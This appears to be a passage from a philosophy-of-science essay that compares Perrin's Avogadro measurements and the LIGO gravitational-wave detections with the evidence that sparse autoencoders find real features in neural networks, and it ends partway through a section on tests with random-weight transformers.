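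Counting grains at different heights and timing their movements should lead to similar values of *N* even if there are no molecules, provided some irregular agitation keeps the distribution of grains steady. In a steady distribution, as many grains must wander upwards past each level as sink through it. If *v* is the speed at which a grain sinks and *H* is the height over which the concentration falls by a factor of 2.718, this balance requires the rate of diffusion *D* to equal *vH*. Perrin's counts make *H* about 42 micrometres, and Stokes's law makes *v* about 0.020 micrometres per second, so *D* is about 0.86 square micrometres per second. The average squared displacement is 2*Dt*, which comes to 103 square micrometres after a minute, so a typical displacement is about 10 micrometres. Einstein's formula gives the same answer with *N* set to 7.1 × 10²³, but the calculation through *v*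 and *H* does not use *N*.

Perrin's measurements of rotation were a harder test, because an unknown agitation might push grains about without spinning them at the corresponding rate. He made spheres 13 micrometres across, some containing tiny bubbles that served as markers, and took about 200 readings of how far they turned. From these readings, Einstein's formula for rotation gave an *N* of 6.5 × 10²³. Nobody had previously known even roughly how fast such grains turn. But this result too was about grains, and a doubter might still say that water agitates everything in it according to one law.

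### Agreement with evidence that has nothing to do with grains

The agreement is more impressive when it extends to phenomena that do not involve resin. The theory of gases had supplied a value of *N* before Perrin began. The viscosity of a gas indicates how far its molecules travel between collisions, and therefore their total surface area. Its resistance to compression indicates their total volume. Dividing the volume by the surface area gives the size of one molecule, and from that *N* can be calculated. For argon the result was 6.2 × 10²³, with an error that Perrin estimated at about 30 per cent.

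The table gives the values that Perrin listed in 1926, with the point at which each calculation brings in molecules or atoms.

| Evidence | *N* (× 10²³) | Where molecules or atoms come in |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of various gases | 4 to 12 | Molecules are small spheres that collide |
| Heights of grains, dilute suspension | 6.8 | A grain has the mean energy of a molecule |
| Heights of grains, concentrated suspension | 6.2 | Crowded grains behave like the molecules of a compressed fluid |
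| Chance variations in concentration | 6.0 | Grains fluctuate in number as molecules do |
| Displacement of grains | 6.4 | A grain has the mean energy of a molecule |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 | The same, with equal energy in rotation |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 | Uneven crowding of molecules scatters light |
| Blue of the sky | 6.5 | Molecules of air scatter light |
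| Light scattered sideways by gases | 6.5 | Molecules of the gas scatter light |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 | Matter shares out energy as in the theory of gases |
| Charges on microscopic dust and droplets | 6.1 | The smallest charge is the charge of one ion |
| Radioactivity | 6.2 to 7.0 | Each particle counted is one atom of helium |

Every row assumes molecules or atoms somewhere, so a doubter can deny that any entry measures *N*, but the agreement between the entries is harder to reject. Perrin showed how to state this agreement without assuming molecules or atoms. Suppose one law gives *N* = *f*(*a*, *a*′, …) and another gives *N* = *g*(*b*, *b*′, …), where *a*, *b* and the rest are measurable quantities. Then *f*(*a*, *a*′, …) = *g*(*b*, *b*′, …), which relates only measurable quantities because *N* has dropped out. For example, a known quantity of electricity splits a standard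 amount of a compound in solution. Dividing that quantity by the smallest charge found on droplets gives nearly the same number as the calculation from resin grains.

Without molecules, there is no obvious reason for the numbers to agree. Suppose a doubter thinks that the number calculated from the droplets could lie anywhere within three powers of ten. The chance that it falls within a factor of 1.25 of the number from the grains is then about 1 in 15. The chance that the numbers from droplets, radioactivity and the blue of the sky all do so independently is about 1 in 3,400. These figures depend on an invented range, and they would be wrong for the numbers from the heights and displacements of grains, which have to agree anyway. The agreement would not be a coincidence if a theory without molecules linked droplets, radioactivity and the sky, but nobody had such a theory. One that introduced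 a separate constant for each phenomenon would leave the agreement unexplained.

### What philosophers have made of the agreement

Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that this agreement calls for a common cause. The experiments were so different and independent that their matching results would be an incredible coincidence unless all of them depended on the same microscopic particles. The term "common cause" is slightly loose here, because the helium in one laboratory and the water in another have no particular event in common. If Salmon is right, they are alike in that both consist of particles whose number per standard amount is *N*.

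Peter Achinstein objected that anyone arguing from coincidence must say how probable molecules were beforehand. His own evidence is that a certain calculation from Perrin's data gave about 6 × 10²³ and kept doing so as Perrin varied the conditions. This description does not presuppose molecules, so the argument does not beg the question. But van Fraassen points out that Achinstein's premises give the molecular hypothesis a probability of at least one half before Perrin starts, and that Achinstein concludes only that the probability rose. A physicist in 1908 may well have started from such a probability, but the argument would hardly persuade someone who thought molecules improbable.

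Stathis Psillos's 2011 account requires less. He argues that earlier work had given the molecular hypothesis a reasonable initial probability, and that Perrin's results would have been very improbable if molecules did not exist. This version seems better, since odds of thousands to one can overcome considerable initial doubt. But the argument works only for evidence that could have failed to agree.

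Van Fraassen thinks philosophers have misread the episode. On his account, nineteenth-century critics of the atomic theory objected mainly that it contained quantities nobody could measure. A good theory has to meet two demands, which he takes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. There must be conditions under which measurements, together with the theory, determine a value for each of its quantities, and different ways of determining the same quantity must agree. A theory can fail the second demand. If molecules are smooth hard spheres, the ratio of a gas's two specific heats should be about 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4, and in 1860 James Clerk Maxwell concluded that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Van Fraassen says Perrin's real achievement was to meet both demands. He notes that Perrin took it for granted that matter consists of particles, and that Perrin's calculations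 treated molecules as hard elastic balls, which physicists already knew was wrong.

This is a plausible account of what Perrin was doing, but his results could still be evidence for molecules. Van Fraassen grants that the measurements could have disagreed, since their results are "up to nature". Their agreement is informative to a doubter for the same reason. The point about hard balls is a good reason not to believe in hard balls, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that matter comes in separate particles, about 6 × 10²³ to the gram-molecule, because most of the rows in the table do not depend on the shape of a molecule.

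Alan Chalmers, replying to van Fraassen in 2011, also separated the core of the theory from its details. He argued that the experiments were a severe test of the claim that heat is the random motion of molecules, but left much about the molecules themselves open. George Smith and Raghav Seth make a different distinction in *Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality* (2020). They hold that Perrin successfully measured the mean energy of the grains but assumed, without establishing it, that the liquid's molecules have the same mean energy. By 1913, work on radioactivity, electric charge and radiation was giving values of *N* clearly below Perrin's 7.05 × 10²³, which made the assumption look doubtful. Smith and Seth still regard his work as a model of theory-dependent (in their term, "theory-mediated") measurement, because it gave other physicists a number to compare with theirs.

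They seem right about what Perrin's grains could show. The grains alone are evidence of an internal agitation of the liquid that follows a definite law. The case for molecules comes from the agreement between the results from the grains and those from droplets, helium and light, which in 1909 was within perhaps 15 or 20 per cent.

### The signal of September 2015

Perrin could compare a dozen kinds of evidence, but the physicists who first detected gravitational waves had one signal, which lasted about a fifth of a second. It reached the two detectors of the American observatory LIGO on 14 September 2015. Each detector sends laser light along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and a passing wave should stretch one arm while it shortens the other. The largest change in length was a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

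The statement "LIGO recorded the merger of two black holes" presupposes nearly everything in dispute. A neutral description is that the detector in Louisiana recorded an oscillation whose frequency rose from about 35 to 250 cycles per second before it died away, and 7 milliseconds later the detector in Washington State, 3,000 kilometres away, recorded almost the same pattern. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel between the detectors, so a wave moving at the speed of light could have caused both signals.

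The LIGO and Virgo collaborations searched the data in two ways. One search compared the data with about 250,000 templates, the wave patterns that general relativity predicts for pairs of black holes or neutron stars of various masses and spins. The other search looked for any brief burst of extra power that appeared in both detectors with a similar shape and at nearly the same time, without using templates.

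To learn how often noise alone would produce such a match, the physicists shifted one detector's record against the other's by more than the time a wave takes to travel between the detectors, then searched again. Any match they found this way had to be accidental. Joseph Weber had hurt his claim by reporting coincidences between records made four hours apart, but here the physicists offset the records on purpose. By repeating this with many different shifts, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of noise.

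| | Search with templates | Search for any burst |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes about the signal | It resembles a wave that relativity predicts for a merging pair | It is brief and looks similar in both detectors |
| How often noise would do as well | Less than once in 203,000 years | Less than once in 22,500 years |
| What it can say about the source | Masses, spins and distance, if relativity is correct | Very little |

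The burst search flagged the signal first, within three minutes. It was not completely neutral, since the figure of 22,500 years applies to a class of bursts whose frequency rises with time, as expected in a merger. Grouping that class with other bursts lowers the figure to about 8,400 years. Even so, someone who doubts that black holes exist, or doubts relativity's equations for them, can accept that noise hardly ever produces such a signal.

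The best-matching template described two black holes of about 36 and 29 times the sun's mass, which merged into one of about 62 and radiated the other three solar masses as gravitational waves. These masses are theory-dependent measurements in the same sense as Perrin's *N*. They are roughly right if relativity describes the source correctly.

Later detections depended more heavily on the theory. A weaker signal in December 2015 stood out clearly only in the search that used templates. A catalogue built this way has a selection problem, because a wave that differed greatly from every template would be less likely to get into it. The catalogue's overall resemblance to relativity's predictions therefore should not count as a separate success for relativity.

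### Whether such signals can test relativity

The same physicists used the September signal to test general relativity. The philosopher Jamee Elder has examined why this looks circular. Nobody can observe a pair of merging black holes except through the wave, so physicists use relativity to infer the masses from the wave and then check whether the wave matches relativity's prediction for those masses.

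The procedure can test the theory because adjusting the masses cannot make a template fit every possible wave. The physicists subtracted the best template from the data, and what was left looked like ordinary detector noise. They concluded that the template accounted for the signal to within about 4 per cent. They also used the early part of the signal, when the black holes were still circling each other, to predict the mass and spin of the final black hole, and then estimated the same quantities from the late part. The estimates agreed within their rather wide margins of error. Both tests meet Glymour's condition that the same calculation could have given a contrary result.

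Some errors could still go undetected. Suppose that real black holes spiral together slightly faster than relativity predicts. Heavier black holes also spiral together faster, so a template with masses that are too large might fit the early part of the signal well, and subtracting it would leave only noise. Comparing the early and late parts could reveal the error, because the same wrong masses would also have to fit the late part. But this comparison would miss a departure from relativity that affected both parts in a matching way.

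A different kind of evidence can remove this worry, but more signals of the same kind would not. In August 2017 the detectors recorded a wave from what physicists took to be two merging neutron stars, and satellites caught a flash of gamma rays less than two seconds later. Telescopes then found the source in a galaxy more than 100 million light years away. That the two signals arrived so close together after travelling so far shows that gravitational waves move at almost exactly the speed of light, as relativity predicts. This comparison does not require knowing the stars' masses.

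### How much of the support comes from eliminating rivals

Both cases involved ruling out alternatives such as noise, traffic and convection currents. John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the support in such inferences usually comes from ruling out alternatives. He studied a series of famous examples, hoping to find what about a good explanation makes it likely to be true, but found instead that the favoured theory won because its competitors failed.

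One of Norton's cases is the faint radiation that reaches the earth from every direction, which Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson noticed in 1964. Norton argues that the discovery was not the immediate triumph for the hot Big Bang theory that textbooks describe, because almost any cosmology could produce some background radiation. It took years of hard work to establish that the radiation had the particular spectrum of a warm body and that rival cosmologies could not account for it. Another case is Thomson's argument about cathode rays. His rivals thought the rays were waves in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but a uniform field would not have bent such waves.

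Norton says that a rival can fail either because the evidence contradicts it or because it needs extra assumptions that have no evidence of their own, which he calls taking on an "evidential debt". Both happened in Perrin's case. Gouy's observations contradicted the idea that traffic or currents move the grains. Nothing contradicted the idea of a continuous liquid with some unknown agitation, but anyone who held it had to assume separate constants for the grains, the droplets and the sky, and then assume that they happened to match. The agreement in Perrin's table is such strong evidence for atoms because it made this debt so large.

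Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, draws a similar lesson and calls the method inference to the only explanation. Scientists assume that a phenomenon has some explanation of a certain kind, list the candidates, and look for further evidence that undermines all but one. If a hypothesis would explain the phenomenon well, that is a reason to investigate it but not to believe it. Woodward compares this to prediction, where the fact that it would be very useful if a few genes predicted diabetes is no evidence that they do.

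Woodward's account fits the burst search closely. The physicists did not have to judge whether a gravitational wave was a lovelier explanation than noise, because they could estimate from the shifted records how rarely noise would produce such a signal. They also checked instruments that monitor earthquakes, lightning and magnetic disturbances. Finally, they had to rule out a planted signal, since the collaboration had sometimes inserted artificial ones to test its analysis. Its leaders confirmed that nobody had planted this one.

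Elimination is less decisive when nobody can list all the candidates, which is the bad-set objection again. In Norton's own example, Thomson defeated the ether-wave theory of cathode rays, but within a few decades quantum theory attributed wave-like properties to electrons.

The risk differs from claim to claim. The claim that something other than noise disturbed both LIGO detectors had few alternatives, and the physicists could test them. The claim that general relativity is exactly right about merging black holes has many more, because every theory of gravity that predicts nearly the same wave is an alternative, and one signal with a margin of 4 per cent cannot rule them out.

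## Features in neural networks: what is claimed and what the evidence assumes

Researchers can read every number in a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute, whereas Perrin could not look inside a drop of water. But the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers still have to work out where in a list a feature such as "this text is in French" might be.

The obvious place to look for a feature is a single neuron, which is one position in the list. Some neurons in image networks have high values only for pictures of one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where a typical neuron has high values for several kinds of text with nothing obvious in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

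### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a possible explanation, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers across all the neurons, and the network can represent several features at once by adding their patterns together. The space has room for more features than neurons because, although only *n* directions in *n* dimensions can be exactly at right angles to each other, the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

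They demonstrated superposition in very small networks. One such network receives five numbers, *x*, has to squeeze them into two, *h*, and then tries to recover the five:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* contains a direction in the plane for each of the five inputs, *b* is a constant added to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *x*′ as close as possible to *x*, weighting errors on some inputs more heavily than errors on others.

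The outcome depended on how often the inputs were zero. When they were hardly ever zero, the network kept the two most important inputs and lost the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A calculation with a regular pentagon shows why this works only for inputs that are usually zero. Suppose one input is 1 and the rest are 0. Measuring *h* along each of the five directions gives 1 for that input, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two further away. If *b* is −0.31, the neighbours drop to zero, ReLU removes the negative values, and only the correct input is left, at 0.69. But if two inputs that are not neighbours are both 1, the output is zero for both of them and 0.31 for the absent input between them. When each input is zero 90% of the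 time, two or more are present only about 8% of the time, so such mistakes are rare enough to be tolerable.

Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is the "ground truth" of this model and not just a useful way to interpret it. That seems right, because the researchers put the five features there themselves, so nobody can dispute what they are. They used synthetic data because no one has a list of the features in a real network, and they warn that it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

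*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons could have some other cause and because the tools researchers use to undo superposition can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. The description "this neuron responds to several unrelated features" arguably already presupposes features. Someone who doubts that features exist could still accept that the inputs for which the neuron's value is high fall into several groups, which people would describe in different words.

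### What "feature" means

Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature, and in 2022 they considered three working definitions:

- A feature is any function of the input. This includes too much, because a mixture such as "cat plus car" would count as a feature just as "cat" does.
- A feature is a property of the input that people can understand. This leaves out too much. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might use some chemical structure that chemists do not yet understand.
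- A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature, for its purposes, as a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The paper calls this definition "slightly circular" and warns against settling on any definition too early.

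The definition of "feature" determines what evidence could show. If any function of the input is a feature, features certainly exist, and no experiment is needed to show it. If features are properties that people understand, a claim to have found one is partly a claim about people. Elhage and colleagues preferred a definition under which "this network represents the feature *F*" is a claim about what would happen in a larger network that nobody has trained. Testing that claim would require assuming that properties come in natural units and that large enough networks assign one neuron to each, which is most of what a doubter disputes.

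Later authors have not agreed on a definition of "feature" either, but some distinguish it from "latent". *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses "latent" for a unit of the tool that researchers apply to a network, and "feature" for a human-interpretable concept that the tool may or may not have captured. This is an improvement because someone who doubts claims about features can still agree that a latent was active.

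### Smith's weak and strong hypotheses

Much of the disagreement about features concerns how many there are and how much of the network they account for. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates two claims that people often treat as one. Smith, who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls a direction an "atom" to avoid assuming that it means anything. The weak hypothesis is that a network represents as atoms some or many of the features it uses. The strong hypothesis is that it represents all, or the vast majority, of them this way.

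He also identifies an assumption, independent of both, that each atom has a single meaning people can understand without reference to the rest of the network. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated some internal step and store the count along a direction, but nobody would recognise the count by looking at which texts make it high.

Only the strong hypothesis together with this assumption implies that a long enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Some researchers have hoped to make networks safe by listing all their features and checking each one, a plan that works only if the catalogue is complete.

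In 2024, Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis. He has since explained that he meant only that there are often fairly uncontroversial examples, and that even "some or many" went a bit beyond this. No number of examples would establish the strong hypothesis, because researchers found them with tools that can only find directions. The examples are like the 50 photographs of curved lines that an assistant picked out of 10,000.

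Smith's argument against the strong hypothesis is that a system can follow a rule without representing it anywhere. For example, a chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched thousands of continuations, in which case no single internal quantity represents the reason for its choice. The hypothesis also leads to a regress. If a network recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how it computes that feature, which might depend on grammar or only on the alphabet. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title.

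These arguments are persuasive against the claim that directions account for everything, but they do not count against the weak hypothesis. Most evidence for particular features comes from a single kind of tool.

### The sparse autoencoder's objective

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, set out the problem it approximately solves. For each activation *x*, the cost is

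‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

and training looks for the dictionary *D* and the coefficients *z* that make the total cost over all activations as small as possible. The parts are as follows:

- *x* is the activation.
- *D* is the dictionary. Each of its columns is a direction, and researchers usually choose to have many more directions than the network has neurons.
- *z* lists how much of each direction to use. Its entries cannot be negative, and ideally most are zero.
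- *Dz* is the rebuilt activation, the sum of the directions weighted by their coefficients.
- ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one.
- ‖*z*‖₁ is the L1 cost, which for coefficients that cannot be negative is just their sum.
- *λ* is a number that the researcher chooses. The larger it is, the more error training will accept in exchange for smaller coefficients.

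No direction may be longer than 1. Otherwise training could make every direction a hundred times longer and every coefficient a hundred times smaller, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations.

Searching for the best *z* separately for every activation would be slow, so the autoencoder computes it in one step, as *z* = *g*(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*). Here *W* and *b* are learned, and *g* is a simple operation such as ReLU, though the choice of *g* matters a great deal.

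### The inference from dictionaries to features

With this in place, the usual argument for features looks like this:

1. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations fairly accurately from a few directions at a time, and many of its coefficients are high mainly for inputs that people can describe in a phrase.
2. If the network represented features as directions, with few of them present in any one input, training would be expected to produce such an autoencoder.
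3. No available rival would explain the result as well.
4. So the network probably represents features as directions, and the dictionary lists many of them.

Premise 1 is worded neutrally here, but published reports often are not. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) reports that researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature "activating across multiple contexts, languages, and modalities". Anyone who accepts this as the fact to be explained has already accepted the conclusion. The table rewords this report and some others like it.

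| Presupposing description | Neutral description |
|---|---|
| The bridge feature fired on this sentence. | One of the autoencoder's coefficients was above zero for this sentence. That coefficient tends to be high for inputs that people judge to be about the Golden Gate Bridge. |
| The bridge feature is active across languages and in images. | The inputs with a high value of that coefficient include texts in several languages, and pictures. |
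| The model contains twelve million interpretable features. | Researchers trained an autoencoder on the model's activations and regard about twelve million of its directions as interpretable, having examined some of them. |
| The network represents more features than it has neurons. | An autoencoder with more directions than the network has neurons rebuilds the activations with a certain error. The researchers chose the number of directions. |

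A doubter who accepts the neutral descriptions of the bridge coefficient has to agree that the activations contain information about whether an input concerns the bridge, and that a simple calculation can extract it whether the input is a picture or text in any of several languages. But a model that can discuss the bridge in several languages must carry such information somehow, and the coefficient doesn't show that one separate unit carries it. The neutral version of the last report doesn't support superposition, since an autoencoder built with a million directions will have that many whatever the network is like.

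The definition of "feature" can also assume the conclusion that features exist. If a feature is any direction in the dictionary of a good autoencoder, that conclusion is true by definition, but it describes the autoencoder. The dictionary is at most evidence for features defined as something the network itself uses.

The sparsity penalty is the least visible of these assumptions. The researchers set *λ* so that the network's activity would be described by "a few directions at a time", and a larger *λ* would have given fewer. Premise 1 makes this sound like a discovery about the network. The size of the remaining error, however, could have turned out otherwise. A fair statement of the evidence therefore gives the error and the number of directions together, along with how well an autoencoder does on data that contain no features. Some researchers have tried untrained networks with random weights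 for this comparison.

### Three points and a third direction

When two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, the penalty can determine which one is chosen. Suppose a network has two neurons and its activations are always (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1), each equally often. A dictionary with one direction along each axis rebuilds all three points exactly. A dictionary that also includes the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) does too, and it can rebuild (1,1) by multiplying that one direction by 1.41.

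| Activation | L1 cost with two directions | L1 cost with three directions |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| Total | 4 | 3.41 |

The error is zero with or without the diagonal, but the L1 penalty is lower with it, so training favors the dictionary that includes it. (The penalty also makes every coefficient slightly too small, but for small *λ* this doesn't change which dictionary training favors.) If the researcher had allowed only two directions, there would have been no third feature to report.

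Two different networks could produce these activations. In one, the first neuron is high for red things, the second is high for squares, and later layers use the two numbers separately. In the other, a later layer reacts only when both are high, so it responds specifically to red squares. Arguably, only the second network has a feature for red squares. But the autoencoder receives the same three points from both networks and returns the same dictionary, which contains a third feature because of the penalty, regardless of how later layers use the activations.

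Smith's larger example has three colours and three shapes, which give six properties and nine combinations. A large enough autoencoder may learn a direction for each combination. If the six property directions are at right angles, the total L1 penalty for the nine combinations is 18 using the six properties and about 12.7 using nine directions. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* makes the same criticism in general terms, that the L1 penalty may lead an autoencoder to learn common combinations rather than the individual features researchers want.

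A defender can reply that the example is unfair because the combination is so common. If red things and squares each appeared independently in 1% of inputs, red squares would appear in one input in 10,000, and a direction for them would save only 0.59 each time. In a dictionary of limited size, training would favor a direction for something more frequent. Researchers designed the method for this situation. *A is for Absorption* (2024) states the theory that an autoencoder should recover the true features if few are active at once and they really are directions.

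The reply is correct, but it shows only that the dictionary lists the network's features if the network has features of the right kind. Similarly, the curve of a line of droplets in a cloud chamber gives a particle's momentum if a particle of known charge made the line. The assumption that features occur independently is also doubtful for language, where properties such as "in French" and "about Paris" often occur together.

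Even people who make their own data can disagree about which features it contains. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes an experiment that used synthetic data built from sets of features and was meant to show an autoencoder learning combinations of them. A reader showed mathematically that directions off the axes described such data better. In reply, the experimenters conceded that the features in the first dataset were not the ones they had wanted and claimed.

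### Each design finds the structure it suits

The penalty is one of several choices that shape a dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues compared four designs that compute the coefficients differently, and worked out which arrangements of activations each one suits.

| Design | How it computes coefficients | Where it should work |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A coefficient is above zero on one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
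| JumpReLU | The same, but values below a threshold become zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | The *k* largest coefficients survive and the rest become zero | Concepts lie at different angles and all need the same number of directions |
| SpaDE | Coefficients depend on the distance from learned example points | Concepts are far apart |

SpaDE was their own design, intended for cases in which the other three should fail.

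One experiment tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate some of the clusters from the rest, but not all of them. Each coefficient received an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the coefficient is above zero for every point in a cluster and for no other point. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK did moderately badly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

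Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK, by design, used the same number of directions for every cluster, and it accounted for 80% of a cluster's variation only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more directions for clusters that varied in more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then moved to real networks. They trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar and asked whether the coefficients matched parts of speech. SpaDE's best coefficients matched perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU did worse, and their best level of sparsity differed between parts of speech. Finally, they used the image network DINOv2 on photographs of ten kinds of object. SpaDE's coefficients again matched most closely, with perfect scores for a few kinds, including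 French horns and petrol pumps.

They conclude that an autoencoder "does not just reveal concepts—it determines what can be seen at all". The experiments with artificial clusters support this well, because the researchers made the clusters and knew what each design should find. The evidence from real networks is weaker because it relies on labels that people supply, such as parts of speech and kinds of object. A coefficient that matches one of these labels is easy to interpret, but the network may divide things up differently.

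SpaDE's perfect scores are also less impressive than they seem, because they are further examples of a method doing well on the kind of structure it was built for. Its designers built it for groups of points that lie far apart and tested it largely on such groups. They acknowledge that it relies on the groups being far apart, that it sometimes splits one concept into several, and that they studied only concepts that exclude one another.

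Researchers have mostly compared autoencoders by plotting error against sparsity, but these plots do not reveal a mismatch between an autoencoder's assumptions and the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that two designs can look alike on such a plot and still pick out different concepts. Autoencoders of one design may therefore agree because they share an error, as thermometers of one kind could in Regnault's test.

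### Rival explanations

Premise 3 requires the hypothesis of separate feature directions to be a better explanation than its rivals. But three rivals explain an autoencoder's good performance about as well, and in some cases explain more.

One claim is that some features need several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then rebuilt the activations using one group at a time. Some groups produced a circle with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order. Engels and colleagues count such a circle as a single two-dimensional feature, provided no change of axes turns it into two independent features or into features that never occur together.

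The order is striking, and one can describe it neutrally. The seven days of the week can lie around a circle in 360 orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so someone who looked at hundreds of groups could easily find the calendar order once by chance. The twelve months can lie in about 20 million orders, so chance is not a serious explanation for their order.

The L1 penalty tends to make an autoencoder cover such a circle with many directions. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. With four directions, pointing both ways along two axes, the penalties for the seven days total about 8.9, even if one day lies exactly on an axis. With one direction per day, they total 7. A researcher who counts directions will report seven features, while Engels and colleagues report one. Their evidence against the simple picture is more credible because they used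 a tool designed to find single directions and found a shape that single directions do not explain.

Calling the arrangement a circle can go beyond the evidence. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, point out that researchers observe a finite number of activations and draw a curve through them. If the model used the whole circle, the positions between days should represent something, such as times of day. Engels and colleagues had found that early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next.

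Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In tens of thousands of web-page excerpts ending in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them. Small changes to an activation affected the model least near the seven days and most between them. The neutral description of these results is "seven clusters in calendar order", which fits seven separate states better than a continuous ring.

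Whether an autoencoder has captured a concept also depends on how "concept" is defined. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that treat a concept as a direction with methods that treat it as a set of points. On the first view, an autoencoder has captured a circle if a fixed group of directions spans the plane containing the circle. On the second, it needs enough points on the circle to reproduce its shape, and an autoencoder could pass either test while failing the other.

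Another rival explanation concerns the angles between directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, directions overlap because the space has too few dimensions to keep them all at right angles. If so, it should hardly matter which ones overlap, just as it doesn't matter which of five interchangeable inputs is at which corner of the pentagon. But the directions for days and months lie in order, and directions with related meanings are often close together.

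Perhaps the basic fact is that a network puts similar texts near each other. A recipe in French would be near other recipes and near other French texts. Activations arranged this way form overlapping clusters, and an autoencoder trained on them would assign directions to the clusters. Its coefficients would be easy to interpret even if the network never handled "French" or "recipe" as a separate unit. Those who believe the network does have such units can add to superposition a theory of the angles between these directions, but an interpretable dictionary alone cannot show that the directions explain the arrangement rather than result from it.

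The remaining rival explanation is that the structure comes from the data. Texts about Monday resemble texts about Tuesday more than texts about Thursday, and a network trained on them may reproduce the pattern without using it. Gupta and colleagues cite recent work showing that statistical regularities in the data can produce shapes of this kind, and that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation in question. For some tasks, Engels and colleagues have evidence that the model uses the circle, because changing it changed the model's answers to questions about days and months. Most directions in a dictionary of millions have not been tested this way.

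### Spearman's one cause and Thomson's many

Psychologists have faced a similar problem. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he inferred a single underlying cause, general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many small causes could produce the same correlations.

If two tests correlate with general intelligence at 0.9 and 0.8 and have nothing else in common, their scores will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. On Thomson's account, there might instead be 1,000 small, independent causes of equal strength, with one test drawing on a random 810 and the other on a random 640. The tests will then share about 518 causes, and their scores will correlate at 518 / √(810 × 640), which is also 0.72. The same translation works for any number of tests, so the correlations cannot be evidence for one account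 over the other.

In factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work, analysts with several factors can also rotate the axes without changing the fit, and they commonly choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. Autoencoders allow the same freedom, and adding a sparsity penalty is a similar choice. It may well be a sensible one, but it means that the factors' being easy to interpret is weak evidence that they are the real causes.

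Spearman and Thomson had only the scores as evidence. Someone who doubts the bridge feature can ask for further evidence, because researchers can run the same autoencoder on a network whose contents they already know, or change an activation and see whether the output changes.

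## Testing feature-finding methods on random networks, known contents and repeated runs

The simplest check on a sparse autoencoder is to run it on an untrained network. If it finds as many plausible features there as in a trained language model, then finding features in the trained model is poor evidence that the model learned them.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Like most language models, these are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on five versions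 of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training, with its original random weights;
- a version with new random weights, which had the same average and spread as the trained ones;
- the same again, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise instead of embeddings, so that the same word looked different each time it occurred.

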